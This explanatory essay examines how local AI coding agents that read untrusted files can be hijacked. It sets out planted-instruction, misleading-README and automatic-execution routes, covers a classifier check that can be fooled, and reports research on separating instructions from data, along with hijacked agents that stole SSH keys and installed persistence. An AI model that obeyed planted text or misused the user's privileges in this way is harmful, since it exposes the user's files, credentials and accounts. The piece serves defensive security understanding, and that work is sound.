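# Why analysing untrusted files with a local AI agent can compromise the user's computer

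## What a local AI agent is and what it can do on your computer

A local AI agent is a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands on the user's own computer. The best-known examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Cursor, and GitHub Copilot. They began as programming tools, but people now use them for other work too. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that Codex had more than five million weekly users, about a fifth of them knowledge workers, who mainly produced things like reports, spreadsheets and contracts. The security problem arises because the agent can both read files that strangers wrote and run commands on the computer where those files are stored.

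Suppose a user downloads a small open-source project, opens its folder in an agent, and asks what the project does and whether its tests pass. The agent lists the files and opens the README, the introductory text file that most projects include. It reads some of the source code, installs the libraries the project needs, runs the tests, and prints a summary a few minutes later. The user typed one sentence and may have clicked through a prompt or two, while the agent read text and ran code written by people the user has never met. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same routine as the new normal in software development.

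Similarly, when a user asks for a summary of a contract that arrived by email, the agent will often run a conversion program or write a short script to extract the text first, though the user may expect it to just read the file.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that turns some of that text into actions. Anthropic defines it as the tools, context management and execution environment that make a model into a working agent, so Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

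An OpenAI engineer, Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how the two parts interact in Codex. Applied to the downloaded project, the cycle goes like this:

1. The harness builds the context, the single sequence of text that the model will read. It contains OpenAI's own instructions, a list of tools the model can call, a description of the current permissions, any standing instructions the user has saved, the name of the current folder, and finally the user's request.
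2. The harness sends the context to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder".
3. The harness compares the tool call with its permission settings. If they allow the action, or if someone approves it, the harness carries it out.
4. The harness appends the result to the context and sends the longer context back to the model.

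Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model returns an answer without a tool call. One user request can trigger hundreds of tool calls.

Text written by a stranger can enter the context at step 4. In Bolin's worked example, the model makes a tool call to read a project's README, and the harness adds the file's contents to the context, labelled as tool output. Other items in the context carry a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give them. These labels inform the model, but it can still act on a sentence in the README as though the user had typed it.

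The README also stays in the context after the model has read it. Each new request to the model includes the conversation so far, so a sentence from the second file the agent reads can still influence the fortieth command it runs. The harness replaces the context with a summary only when it grows too long, and the summary may still contain some of what was in the file.

Claude Code loads a file of project instructions, named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, at the start of a session. Anthropic says that CLAUDE.md enters the context as a user message. The user may have written this file, but a downloaded project can include one written by the project's author.

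### What a command inherits from the user's account

When the harness runs a command, the operating system starts a new process. On Windows, that process runs with the user's identity. Microsoft's *Access tokens* explains that every process running on a user's behalf has a copy of that user's access token, which records the account's identity and privileges. Windows checks this token when the process tries to use a protected resource. macOS and Linux similarly attach a user identity to each process. By default, none of these systems distinguishes a command the user typed from one a model proposed after reading a README.

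Unless something else restricts them, the agent's commands run with the user's privileges and can read, change, run or send whatever the operating system lets that account. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* includes this in its definition of a computer use agent, which acts with the same access and permissions as the signed-in user. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

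On a typical personal computer that covers a lot:

- Documents and source code. An unrestricted command can read, change or delete the user's tax records and other clients' projects just as easily as the folder under examination.
- Saved keys and tokens. Developers often keep SSH keys on disk, which log them in to other computers, along with credentials for cloud services. In tests by Liu and colleagues, hijacked assistants searched the file system for both. Whoever obtains these can go on to servers and accounts that were never on the user's machine.
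- Browser sessions. Browsers store cookies that keep a person logged in to email, shops and banks. These have some protection of their own. Google (2024) acknowledged that the standard Windows mechanism shielded Chrome's cookies from other users of the computer but not from malicious programs running as the logged-in user, and Chrome then began to tie the encryption to the identity of the application. That makes theft harder for another program in the same account, though it covers only one browser on one operating system.
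- The network. A process can usually open connections to the internet, so it can send out what it has read and download more programs.
- Programs that start by themselves. An ordinary account can set programs to run at login or on a schedule. The hijacked assistants in Liu and colleagues' tests installed scheduled jobs to keep access open. Closing the agent does not remove such a job.

An administrator can also change the operating system itself, install drivers, and read other people's files on the same computer. The first account on a new Windows or Mac computer is normally an administrator account, but the programs it starts run with ordinary rights until the user approves a request for more, often by entering a password. Some of the actions that Liu and colleagues recorded, such as creating new user accounts, usually require this approval.

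The separation between user and administrator rights protects the system and its other users, but it does little for the user whose account is running the hostile command. Nearly everything in the list above can be done without administrator rights. On a machine with a single owner, the personal files are usually what is worth stealing.

### Local agents, cloud agents and chatbots

A hostile document can do less harm when a plain chatbot reads it than when an agent does. Liu and colleagues point out that the damage from a manipulated chatbot is limited to text, which the user can review and reject. A manipulated agent may already have run the attacker's command by the time the user sees any text.

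A cloud agent runs commands on another computer. According to Anthropic, cloud sessions of Claude Code run by default on infrastructure that Anthropic manages, and start from a fresh copy of the user's code repository. A hostile command there can damage that copy or misuse any credentials the user has given the session, but it cannot directly reach the documents and keys on the user's laptop.

An agent is local if its commands run on the user's own computer, regardless of where the model or the screen is. Bolin calls the command-line version of Codex a local software agent even though it sends its context over the internet to OpenAI's servers at every step of the loop. Users can also point it at a different server, even one on the same desk, without changing the commands' privileges. A Claude Code session steered from a phone through the Remote Control feature is still local, because the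 files and the execution remain on the computer at home. The same product name often covers both agents that run commands locally and agents that run them elsewhere, so knowing that someone uses Codex is not enough to tell which machine is exposed.

Published adoption figures also do not clearly separate local agents from cloud agents. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), based on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, reports that 90 percent used coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026 and 68 percent used them daily, counting local and cloud agents together. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found much lower daily use in April 2026, at 37 percent of all respondents (up from 14 percent in 2025) and 40 percent of developers. Presumably the two surveys reached different people, or their respondents understood "agent" differently. By either measure,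 a large share of programmers now use agents every day. OpenAI's two agent products, Codex and the more general ChatGPT Work, together passed ten million weekly users in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026).

### Names for the attack and for the controls

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that an agent will read, to make the model act for the attacker instead of the user. The text can be in a README, a code comment, a web page or the output of a tool. The injection is "indirect" because the attacker never types anything to the model; the user brings the text in by asking about the file. An older security term, "confused deputy", describes a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

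Remote code execution means that an attacker runs code of their choosing on someone else's machine. The attacker is remote, and may never connect to the machine, since a file can deliver the attack. NVIDIA uses the term for an attack its researchers presented in August 2025, in which material planted in a code repository led an agent to run the attacker's program on a developer's computer.

The two terms overlap but don't mean the same thing. Planted text might do no more than slant a summary, and running a malicious project's tests executes its code even if the README contains nothing deceptive.

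The products offer two kinds of control against both, which are easy to confuse. A sandbox is an enforced limit on the files, network and system functions that the agent's commands can reach. A permission mode determines which actions the agent can take without asking first. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the sandbox sets the technical boundary, while the approval policy determines when Codex must ask before crossing it.

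Codex applies its sandbox in the default permissions mode. In the usual setting, called workspace-write, the agent can read files, edit those in the project folder and run routine commands. Programs started by those commands, such as a test runner, inherit the same limits. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, network access is off in this setting unless the user enables it. However, Bolin notes that the sandbox covers Codex's own command tool but not tools the user has connected from elsewhere, which must enforce their own limits.

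Permission modes go by different names in different products, but they come down to three arrangements:

- Ask each time. In Claude Code's Manual mode, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes, the harness shows an approval prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Reading the project's files needs no approval, so a hostile text is normally in the context before the user sees the first prompt.
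- Automated check. In Claude Code's auto mode a second model, a classifier, reviews most actions in the user's place and blocks the ones it rates as risky. Codex has a counterpart called auto-review with a narrower job: a separate reviewer agent rules on requests to cross the sandbox boundary, while actions that the sandbox already allows go ahead without review. OpenAI calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".
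- No check. Claude Code's bypass mode runs almost everything immediately, and Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated containers or virtual machines, which keep the agent's commands apart from the rest of the computer. Full access in Codex removes the approval prompts and the sandbox together.

Codex starts with its sandbox on and asks the user for permission to cross the sandbox's boundary. From version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts terminal sessions in auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* justified this partly by observing that users approve 97 percent of prompts anyway. Claude Code's sandbox is off unless the user turns it on, and while it is off, any command the classifier allows runs with the user's full privileges.

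## The argument in steps, and the trust boundaries that are missing

A stranger's file can exploit the agent's privileges only if several things are true at once. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. An outsider controls the contents of a file that the agent examines.
2. Those contents reach the model, or they reach the harness and the other software it starts.
3. Once there, they can influence which code runs on the computer.
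4. That code runs with the user's privileges.
5. Nothing independent of the model and the file stops it.

If all five hold, the outsider can run code of their choosing with the user's privileges. This doesn't establish how often such attacks succeed, but even a low rate is not very reassuring. An attack that works one time in a hundred will compromise about ten of the first thousand people who open the file, and extra copies cost the attacker almost nothing.

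If any premise is false, the conclusion no longer follows. For example, a user who examines only files they wrote themselves has no outsider to worry about. This is hard to arrange, because even a trusted colleague's project usually includes libraries and comments by other people. Checking a digital signature doesn't remove the risk either, because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out, authentication shows where something came from, not whether it is safe.

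The contents might also never reach the model. For example, the harness can work out how much disk space a folder takes up from the file sizes, without opening any files. In other cases the model reads the contents, but they can't influence what runs, because the model has no tools or because the harness fixed the list of actions before the model read the file. A malicious README can then only distort the summary.

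Another option is to let the hostile code run somewhere it has little to steal. In a virtual machine that holds only a copy of the project and any credentials the user put there, the code can access those but not the user's own account.

That leaves the independent check, such as a sandbox that blocks the network or a person who refuses the command. To make the last premise false, the check has to cover every action that could do the damage, which security engineers call complete mediation, and it has to hold up when an attacker tries to fool it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a second language model used as the check is still vulnerable to inputs designed to exploit gaps in its reasoning. On that view, a classifier like Claude Code's makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out.

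A user can check some of these premises in advance, such as which account the commands run under and whether a sandbox is on. Only experiments can show how likely a file is to influence a particular model and how likely a classifier is to catch the result.

### Three routes from a file to a running program

In the earlier example of the downloaded project, the user asks what it does and whether its tests pass. Suppose the folder also contains a small program called `greet`, which writes `hello.txt` to the user's desktop. The program is harmless, but the user never asked for it. If `hello.txt` appears, the project's author has run code with the user's privileges. This could happen in three ways.

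In a planted-instruction attack, the author adds a sentence to the README instructing AI agents to run `greet`. The sentence has nothing to do with the user's question, but the model follows it as if the user had typed it. Most research on indirect prompt injection has studied this kind of attack.

In the misleading-content case, the README describes `greet` as a set-up step that the tests need. None of the text is addressed to an agent. The model runs `greet` while still trying to do what the user asked, because the README has misled it about what the task requires. This is also indirect prompt injection, but it is much harder to spot because honest projects have set-up steps too.

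Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a version of this against Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. The agents ran commands from an outsider's comment on a project's discussion page because the models mistook it for a maintainer's comment. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, also got its code to run on the host machine when agents reviewed an untrusted project for security problems. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the agent in that test judged a program safe and then ran it.

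In automatic execution, the author puts `greet` where other software will start it. A test runner might load it before the first test, or a package manager (the program that installs a project's libraries) might run it during installation. The model runs the tests without deciding to run `greet`, which it may never have read. Sometimes the model isn't involved at all. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) showed that, once the user had marked a folder as trusted, project settings could make Codex and Claude Code start a program with no response from the model and no approval of a command.

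An attacker can combine these, for example by using a misleading README to get the model to install a library whose installer compromises the user's computer.

### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Planted instructions look a lot like SQL injection, an older problem that programmers know how to solve. Many websites keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, an attacker types something into a form and the database executes part of it as a command. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which argues that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists.

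It helps to see why the SQL fix works. Suppose a club's website looks up a member's phone number by pasting whatever name the visitor typed into a command:

`SELECT phone FROM members WHERE name = '` + typed name + `'`

This works for Smith but fails for O'Brien, because the database reads the apostrophe as the end of the name and parses the remaining letters as more SQL. The typed data has changed the structure of the command by accident. An attacker does this on purpose, with text that forms a valid command.

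The fix is a parameterised query. The website sends the command with a placeholder in it, and sends the name separately:

`SELECT phone FROM members WHERE name = ?`

The database works out the structure of the command before it reads the name, so all it can do with the name is compare it with the stored ones. It treats O'Brien, and any string an attacker might type, as an ordinary name.

Suppose the harness uses the model to summarise a README. It joins the request to the text of the file and sends the model the result. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p ‖ d), where F is the model, p is the prompt, d is the data and ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end. In the same notation, with q for the command, the unsafe website computes run(parse(q ‖ d)) and the safe one computes run(parse(q), d). The safe version is possible because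 parsing is a separate step that can finish before the data arrive. A language model has no equivalent of the question mark in the safe website's command, because it has no separate parsing step and works out what to do from the whole sequence at once.

A harness can still mark where the README starts and ends, but the markers are just more text in the same sequence, and the model may misread them. Programmers who can't use parameterised queries sometimes neutralise special characters such as the apostrophe instead. This works because a database follows exact rules about what those characters mean. Choi and colleagues found that models interpret structure much more loosely and sometimes mistake neutralised characters for real boundaries, so they treat part of an outsider's text as trusted information from the tool. Across six models, attacks that relied on this succeeded in 31 to 43 percent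 of attempts when the data was in JSON, a common format for structured data.

According to David C's post, a model doesn't distinguish data from instructions because "there is only ever 'next token'", meaning the next word or word fragment that the model predicts. The post concludes that prompt injection may never be mitigated as completely as SQL injection. This seems right as a claim about guarantees, but it doesn't establish how often a given model will fail. Training can make a model much less likely to obey text in a file, and researchers can measure by how much. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes a bit further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always find a way past defences that rely on the model to separate data from instructions.

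### What perfect separation would leave open

The misleading README would still fool a model that never treated anything in a file as an instruction. Such a model would ignore a planted sentence telling it to run `greet`. But the README claims that the tests need `greet`, and the model has to use statements like this about the project to answer the user's question.

Choi and colleagues have evidence that a defence can block nearly all planted instructions and still be vulnerable to attacks that pass off an outsider's data as trusted data. Against the strongest agent defences they tested, planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7 percent of attempts, while attacks using falsely trusted data succeeded in up to 50 percent. The 50 percent figure was the worst result, not a typical one.

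A stricter rule would forbid the agent from acting on anything a file says. This would protect against the misleading README, but it would also stop the agent from following honest set-up steps, which users often want it to do. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The request is fine if the approval is real, but an agent that ignores all such claims would ignore a real approval too.

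Their formal argument compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the claim is true and the agent should act. In the other, an attacker made the claim up. Because the agent has the same information in both, it must act with the same probability, p. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − p. These two error rates always add up to one, so an agent that acts 90 percent of the time blocks only 10 percent of the legitimate requests but carries out 90 percent of the attacks.

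The agent can tell the two situations apart by checking the claim against something the attacker doesn't control. It could ask the department head or, in the case of `greet`, run the tests without it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that indistinguishable pairs will always exist, because this depends on what the agent can verify. They expect such pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision, which is plausible, but the proof doesn't establish it.

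Automatic execution would carry on as before, since it doesn't depend on how the model interprets the file.

### Five missing boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where a system has to stop material from a less trusted source from gaining the authority of a more trusted one. Separating instructions from data would create one such boundary. At least five are missing or incomplete when a local agent examines a stranger's files:

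- The user's request and the contents of files. Both end up in the same context. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the role labels and warnings there as useful engineering practices that don't create a hard security boundary.
- Project data and configuration. A downloaded folder can contain settings for the very programs that will examine it, including the names of other programs to start. Zed, a code editor, holds back a project's settings, tasks, language servers (helper programs that analyse code) and MCP servers (programs that give an agent extra tools) until the user trusts the folder. Developers who inspect only the source code can easily miss all of these.
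- Reading and executing. People tend to think of analysis as a kind of reading, but a lot of analysis software runs the code it analyses. Snyk's *Visual Studio Code workspace trust* warns that its security scanner may start a project's package manager to find out which libraries the project uses, and that a malicious configuration can turn this into code execution. An agent blurs the line further, because it can switch from reading to running in the middle of a task without a new request from the user.
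- The agent's authority and the user's. By default, the operating system treats the two as the same. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes what this means in an attack: the attacker is the one who effectively starts the action, but the authority behind it is the user's. The harm therefore grows with whatever authority is available at that moment.
- The workspace and the rest of the machine. The workspace is the folder that the user opened in the agent. Without a sandbox it is only a starting location. A sandbox like Codex's restores part of this boundary.

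Whichever route starts `greet`, it can write `hello.txt` to the desktop only if it has authority to write there and nothing confines it to the workspace. Restoring either of the last two boundaries would therefore stop all three versions of the attack, even if the README completely misled the model.

### The confused deputy and ambient authority

Security researchers described programs that misuse their authority on behalf of an outsider long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article by Hardy, tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers there could use a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. They could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output.

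The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and saved them in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A customer once gave the name of the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer presumably had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

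Hardy could not find a faulty line in the compiler. The code for writing debugging output had been correct, and only became dangerous when Tymshare gave the compiler extra permissions. Checking for the name of the billing file wouldn't have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files and would later hold more. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to specify which one to use for a particular file.

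In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) named the underlying arrangement ambient authority, which they define as "authority that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens by itself if the person in front of it is allowed through. File permissions on Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux and macOS, work this way. A program names a file, and the system decides whether to open it based on the account the program runs under, without requiring the program to indicate why it should have access.

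A local agent works this way. It might open the project's source code because the user asked about it, then open the user's SSH keys because of something in the README. The operating system has no basis for allowing one and refusing the other.

Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant access to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it, so they couldn't pass one to the compiler. Miller and colleagues add that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confused deputies but doesn't guarantee it, since a program can still use a capability for the wrong purpose.

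That caveat matters more for agents than it did for the compiler. *Silent Egress* (2026) notes that in the traditional cases it is unclear whom the deputy is serving, while with an agent it is unclear what the user wanted. A compiler's programmer knows which line of code writes statistics and which writes debugging output, and can attach the right capability to each. A model generates an agent's next action after reading the request and the README together, so there is no fixed line of code to attach a capability to. David C distinguishes language models, which are "inherently confusable", from ordinary confused deputies, which can be fixed.

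Capabilities would still help by limiting which files the agent can open. An agent that held a capability only for the project folder could not open the SSH keys, even if it were thoroughly confused.

Hardy also briefly mentions a related problem, the Trojan horse. When people run a program, they give it their own authority, which a malicious program can use. This describes automatic execution better than the confused deputy does. If `greet` runs as part of the project's tests, the author's code already has the user's privileges and doesn't need to confuse a deputy to get them.

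### Least privilege and the privilege-drop rule

Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user should operate with only the privileges needed for the job. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) traces the principle to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, and argues that agents violate it when they hold broad or long-lived permissions that go beyond the task. Following the principle limits the damage even if nobody recognises the attack.

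To test the downloaded project, an agent needs to read and change files in one folder, run the tests, and perhaps download some libraries. It doesn't need to read the user's tax records, browser cookies or SSH keys, or to install programs that start at login, but an agent with the user's full privileges can do all of this. This violates the principle of least privilege. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examined eleven real attacks on agents and found a violation of this principle in at least six.

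It is hard to decide what the job needs. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, but an agent's task comes from the user's typed request and can change along the way. "See whether the tests pass" might or might not need the network, and the agent often finds out by reading the project, which an attacker controls. If a statement in the README that the tests need more permissions is enough to grant them, the agent is no longer limited to what the job needs.

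To avoid this, a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. David C repeats this rule, which came out of a discussion on X between Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, and Baibhav Bista. The NCSC post applies the rule to email. Nobody would give a random person who emails them access to their privileged tools, so a model that reads email from random people shouldn't have that access either.

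Let U be the user's privileges and A the privileges that the user would be willing to give the README's author directly. Under the rule, an agent that has read the README should have only the privileges in both sets, U ∩ A. If it then reads a file by a second author with privileges B, it should have only U ∩ A ∩ B. The agent can't regain privileges by moving on to another file, because the README stays in the context. For a complete stranger, A might include little more than answering the user's question and running code on a disposable machine.

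Under this rule, the agent's permissions depend on what it has read, so the rule works whether or not the model can tell an honest README from a dishonest one. It covers planted instructions and misleading content equally well. If a project's settings can start a program automatically before the model has read anything, the harness would need to lower privileges when the user opens the folder, because waiting until the model opens a file would be too late.

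The main drawback is that useful work often mixes sources. An agent that looked up one public web page while fixing a bug would no longer be allowed to publish the fix. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the general problem as label explosion. Nobody can yet trace which parts of a model's input led to which parts of its output, so a cautious system has to treat all of the output as affected by everything in the context. Soon every action is labelled "untrusted" and the label stops being useful. Designers can allow exceptions, such as trusting a library's official documentation for one purpose, but someone then has to decide which exceptions are safe. Several research groups have built systems meant to preserve more of the agent's usefulness.

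### Was downloaded code not always dangerous?

A sceptic could reply that none of this is new, because running a stranger's code has always been risky and an agent is just another way of doing it. Much of this is true. Hardy was writing about Trojan horses in 1988. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, introduced a Restricted Mode in 2021, well before coding agents were common, so that people could browse unfamiliar code more safely. VS Code's *Workspace Trust Extension Guide* explains that ordinary language extensions may run code from the open folder in order to work. If a user was going to run a project's tests anyway, letting an agent run them adds little to that particular risk.

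The traditional advice to look at code before running it assumed that looking was fairly safe. A README opened in a plain text editor can't start a program, but in an agent's context it can influence what the agent runs next, as can a code comment or a contract that arrived by email. A user who asks an agent to check whether a project is safe may see this as a precaution, but in AI Now's test that request led to the attacker's code running.

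The objection is right about automatic execution, where the danger mostly existed already and the agent may trigger it sooner or more often. It doesn't cover planted instructions or misleading content, which make text that used to be harmless a way to run code. Datadog Security Labs advises readers to "treat trusting a project like running its setup script", which also seems about right for opening an untrusted folder in an agent.

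### Can people not be deceived too?

A human developer who read the misleading README might also have run `greet`. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument about identical-looking situations applies to anyone who has to act on a claim they can't check, not just to language models. If we still let people work with their full privileges, it may seem unfair to hold agents to a higher standard.

One difference is that an attacker can easily practise. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a model write deceptive emails to get an email assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026, to send an email that the user hadn't authorised. The attacking model revised its emails after each failure. Emails from the researchers' existing test set, which nobody had optimised, succeeded in under 1 percent of cases. The attacking model's first attempts succeeded in 61.4 percent of cases, and with three series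 of up to fifteen attempts each, it reached 96.7 percent. Without further changes, the best of these emails also worked on other companies' models in 63 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the model.

An attacker can practise in private on a copy of the model that an agent uses, then send the attack that works to everyone who uses that model. Practising on a human target would make that person suspicious. A person can also phone a colleague about a strange request, while an agent can only use the checks that its harness provides.

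The experiment didn't test people on the same emails, so it doesn't show that models are more gullible than humans. It also tested an email assistant rather than a coding agent examining files. Even if an agent were exactly as careful as its user, the objection would not show that the user's files are safe. Organisations limit what one employee can do alone because employees sometimes fall for fraud, but an agent running with the user's full privileges has no such limit.

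## Experiments on whether models keep instructions and data apart

Researchers don't need to build a complete agent to test whether a model obeys planted instructions. They can give the model a task and some text containing an unrelated instruction, then check whether it follows that instruction. These tests isolate one step of the attack. They don't measure how often attacks on complete coding agents succeed, which also depends on the harness, and they don't cover automatic execution.

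### The SEP score

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a way to put a number on separation. They take a short instruction, which they call a probe, and place it in two positions. In one test it is part of the instructions, where the model should follow it. In the other it is part of the data, where the model should treat it as text. If the model separates the two well, its responses will be very different. They define the separation score as:

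sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

Here g is the model, s is the task, d is the data, x is the probe, and + joins two texts. D measures how much the model's responses differ between the probe's two positions, and E averages this over many examples. A model that just joins its two inputs processes the same text, s + x + d, in both cases, so its score is zero.

Nobody can calculate this exactly, because a model has too many possible responses. The researchers instead chose probes with a one-word answer that would almost never appear otherwise. In one example, the model must classify a text about a product launch that met with indifference as positive, negative or neutral. The probe asks what a group of crows is called, so a response containing the word "murder" shows that the model answered it. When the probe was in the data, GPT-4 correctly called the text negative, then added the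 name for a group of crows.

The practical score covers only the probes that a model answers when they are instructions. It is the share of these that the model doesn't answer when they are data. If a model answers 80 out of 100 probes as instructions, and still answers 60 of those 80 as data, its score is 20/80, or 25 percent. Leaving out the other 20 probes stops a model from scoring well just because it can't answer the questions. A separate utility score, 80 percent in this case, is the share of all probes that the model answers when they are instructions.

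Nine models scored between 13.3 and 73.2 percent on the resulting dataset of 9,160 examples, called SEP. The smaller model in a family often scored higher than the larger one, possibly because it struggled to do two things at once. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score from 20.8 to 95.3 percent but didn't help one of the other models. Extra training raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5 to 95.5 percent but lowered their average utility from 67.8 to 50 percent. All of these models are now old, and GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it helped to generate the dataset.

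A high score also doesn't show what the model did with the probe instead of obeying it. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) designed tests that do show this in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*. In one, the model has to list the universities in a text that includes an inserted question about which state Stanford is in. A model that obeys the question answers "California", one that treats it as data includes Stanford in its list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out.

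In 252 scenarios with simulated tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never followed the planted instruction, but they ignored its content in 27 to 47 percent of cases. A summary of a README could therefore leave out real set-up steps.

Hermon and colleagues work out when dropping a suspicious passage is worthwhile. If α is the probability that the passage is an attack, a system should drop it when

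α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

where C_fid is the cost of losing honest text and C_sec is the cost of a successful attack. If an attack costs 99 times as much as a lost sentence, the system should drop anything with more than a 1 percent chance of being hostile. An agent with the user's full privileges would therefore have to throw away a lot of honest text, while one on a disposable machine could afford to keep more of it.

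### Marking data inside the network

A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Normally the word "run" has the same embedding in a user's request as in a stranger's README, and the model has to use the surrounding text to tell them apart. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives tokens in the data a different embedding by grouping the numbers into pairs and rotating each pair by 90 degrees, so (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The software running the model selects which text to rotate, so an attacker can't prevent the rotation by typing something into the file.

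The researchers then trained the altered models on about 52,000 ordinary examples of following instructions, none of them attacks, and compared them with models that had the same training but only had text markers and a prompt to show where the data was. Across six models, ASIDE raised the SEP score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, mostly with little change in usefulness. To check that the rotation was responsible, the researchers gave the probes in the data unrotated embeddings. The model then followed the probes almost twice as often.

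ASIDE doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore planted instructions. On one standard set of indirect prompt injections, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent, but on another it fell from 45 to 36 percent, and one of the six models did slightly worse. A simple classifier could tell instructions from data perfectly using the activity in ASIDE's first layer, yet the models still sometimes followed instructions in the data. The rotation makes the distinction available to later layers but doesn't force them to act on it, whereas the designs exempt from the impossibility theorem in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) enforce separation by construction.

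Some of the improvement also comes from the model ignoring text. When Hermon and colleagues tested ASIDE on Llama 3.1 8B, the share of probes the model obeyed fell from 49.1 to 5.7 percent, but the share it ignored rose from 7.7 to 24.7 percent.

The ASIDE experiments used models with at most about 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and each test was a single exchange. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps, and its harness would have to label every piece of text correctly, which is difficult. For example, Claude Code passes a project's CLAUDE.md file to the model as a user message, so a harness that labelled text by message type would mark that file as instructions even if a stranger wrote it. Even correct labels would not stop a misleading README from deceiving the agent.

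### Training a model to rank instructions by source

Instead of changing the network's design, developers can train a model to give some sources priority over others. OpenAI's order is system, developer, user, then tool output, which includes the contents of files. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define this as a procedure. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and go through the sources from the highest rank to the lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy source i, then:

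Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

If the system message tells the model to keep a PIN secret and the user asks for it, the model can't follow both instructions, so it ignores the user's request.

However, this rule applies only when instructions conflict. If the README contains an instruction to run `greet`, the model can run it and still answer the user's question. Read literally, the rule requires the model to do both. Guo and colleagues also describe tool output as untrusted and want the model to ignore instructions planted there, but the ranking alone is not enough to achieve that.

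OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini to follow higher-ranked instructions over conflicting lower-ranked ones, using simple tasks such as keeping a PIN secret or including a particular word. A second model tried to make it break the higher-ranked instruction, revising its message after each failure, and a short program checked whether the instruction had been followed. After training, average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Robustness on OpenAI's internal set of fixed prompt injections rose from 44 to 100 percent.

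OpenAI also paid 127 people to attack the models, with bonuses for success. They broke the original model on 36.2 percent of tasks and the trained one on 11.7 percent, despite averaging 52 attempts per task against the trained model, compared with 33 against the original. The tasks resembled those in the training data rather than the prompt injection test, so the 11.7 percent doesn't directly contradict the perfect score on that test. But the trained model could still fail when people kept revising their attacks. When the researchers trained another model to attack it, the attacker's success rate started low and gradually climbed.

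*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) includes a case close to the `greet` example. A user asked for an analysis of a code repository whose README contained an instruction to run an installer, and a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, tried to run it. The researchers then trained the model on 9,544 pairs of instructions in which each instruction was to process the other, and the higher-ranked one took priority. After this, the model summarised the repository and asked before running anything. Across four sets of tests, the researchers measured performance with a conflicting instruction as a share of performance without one, and training raised this share by 34.3 points. They didn't test attacks designed against the trained model, and they say it's unknown whether the gains would survive them.

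### Fixed and adaptive attacks

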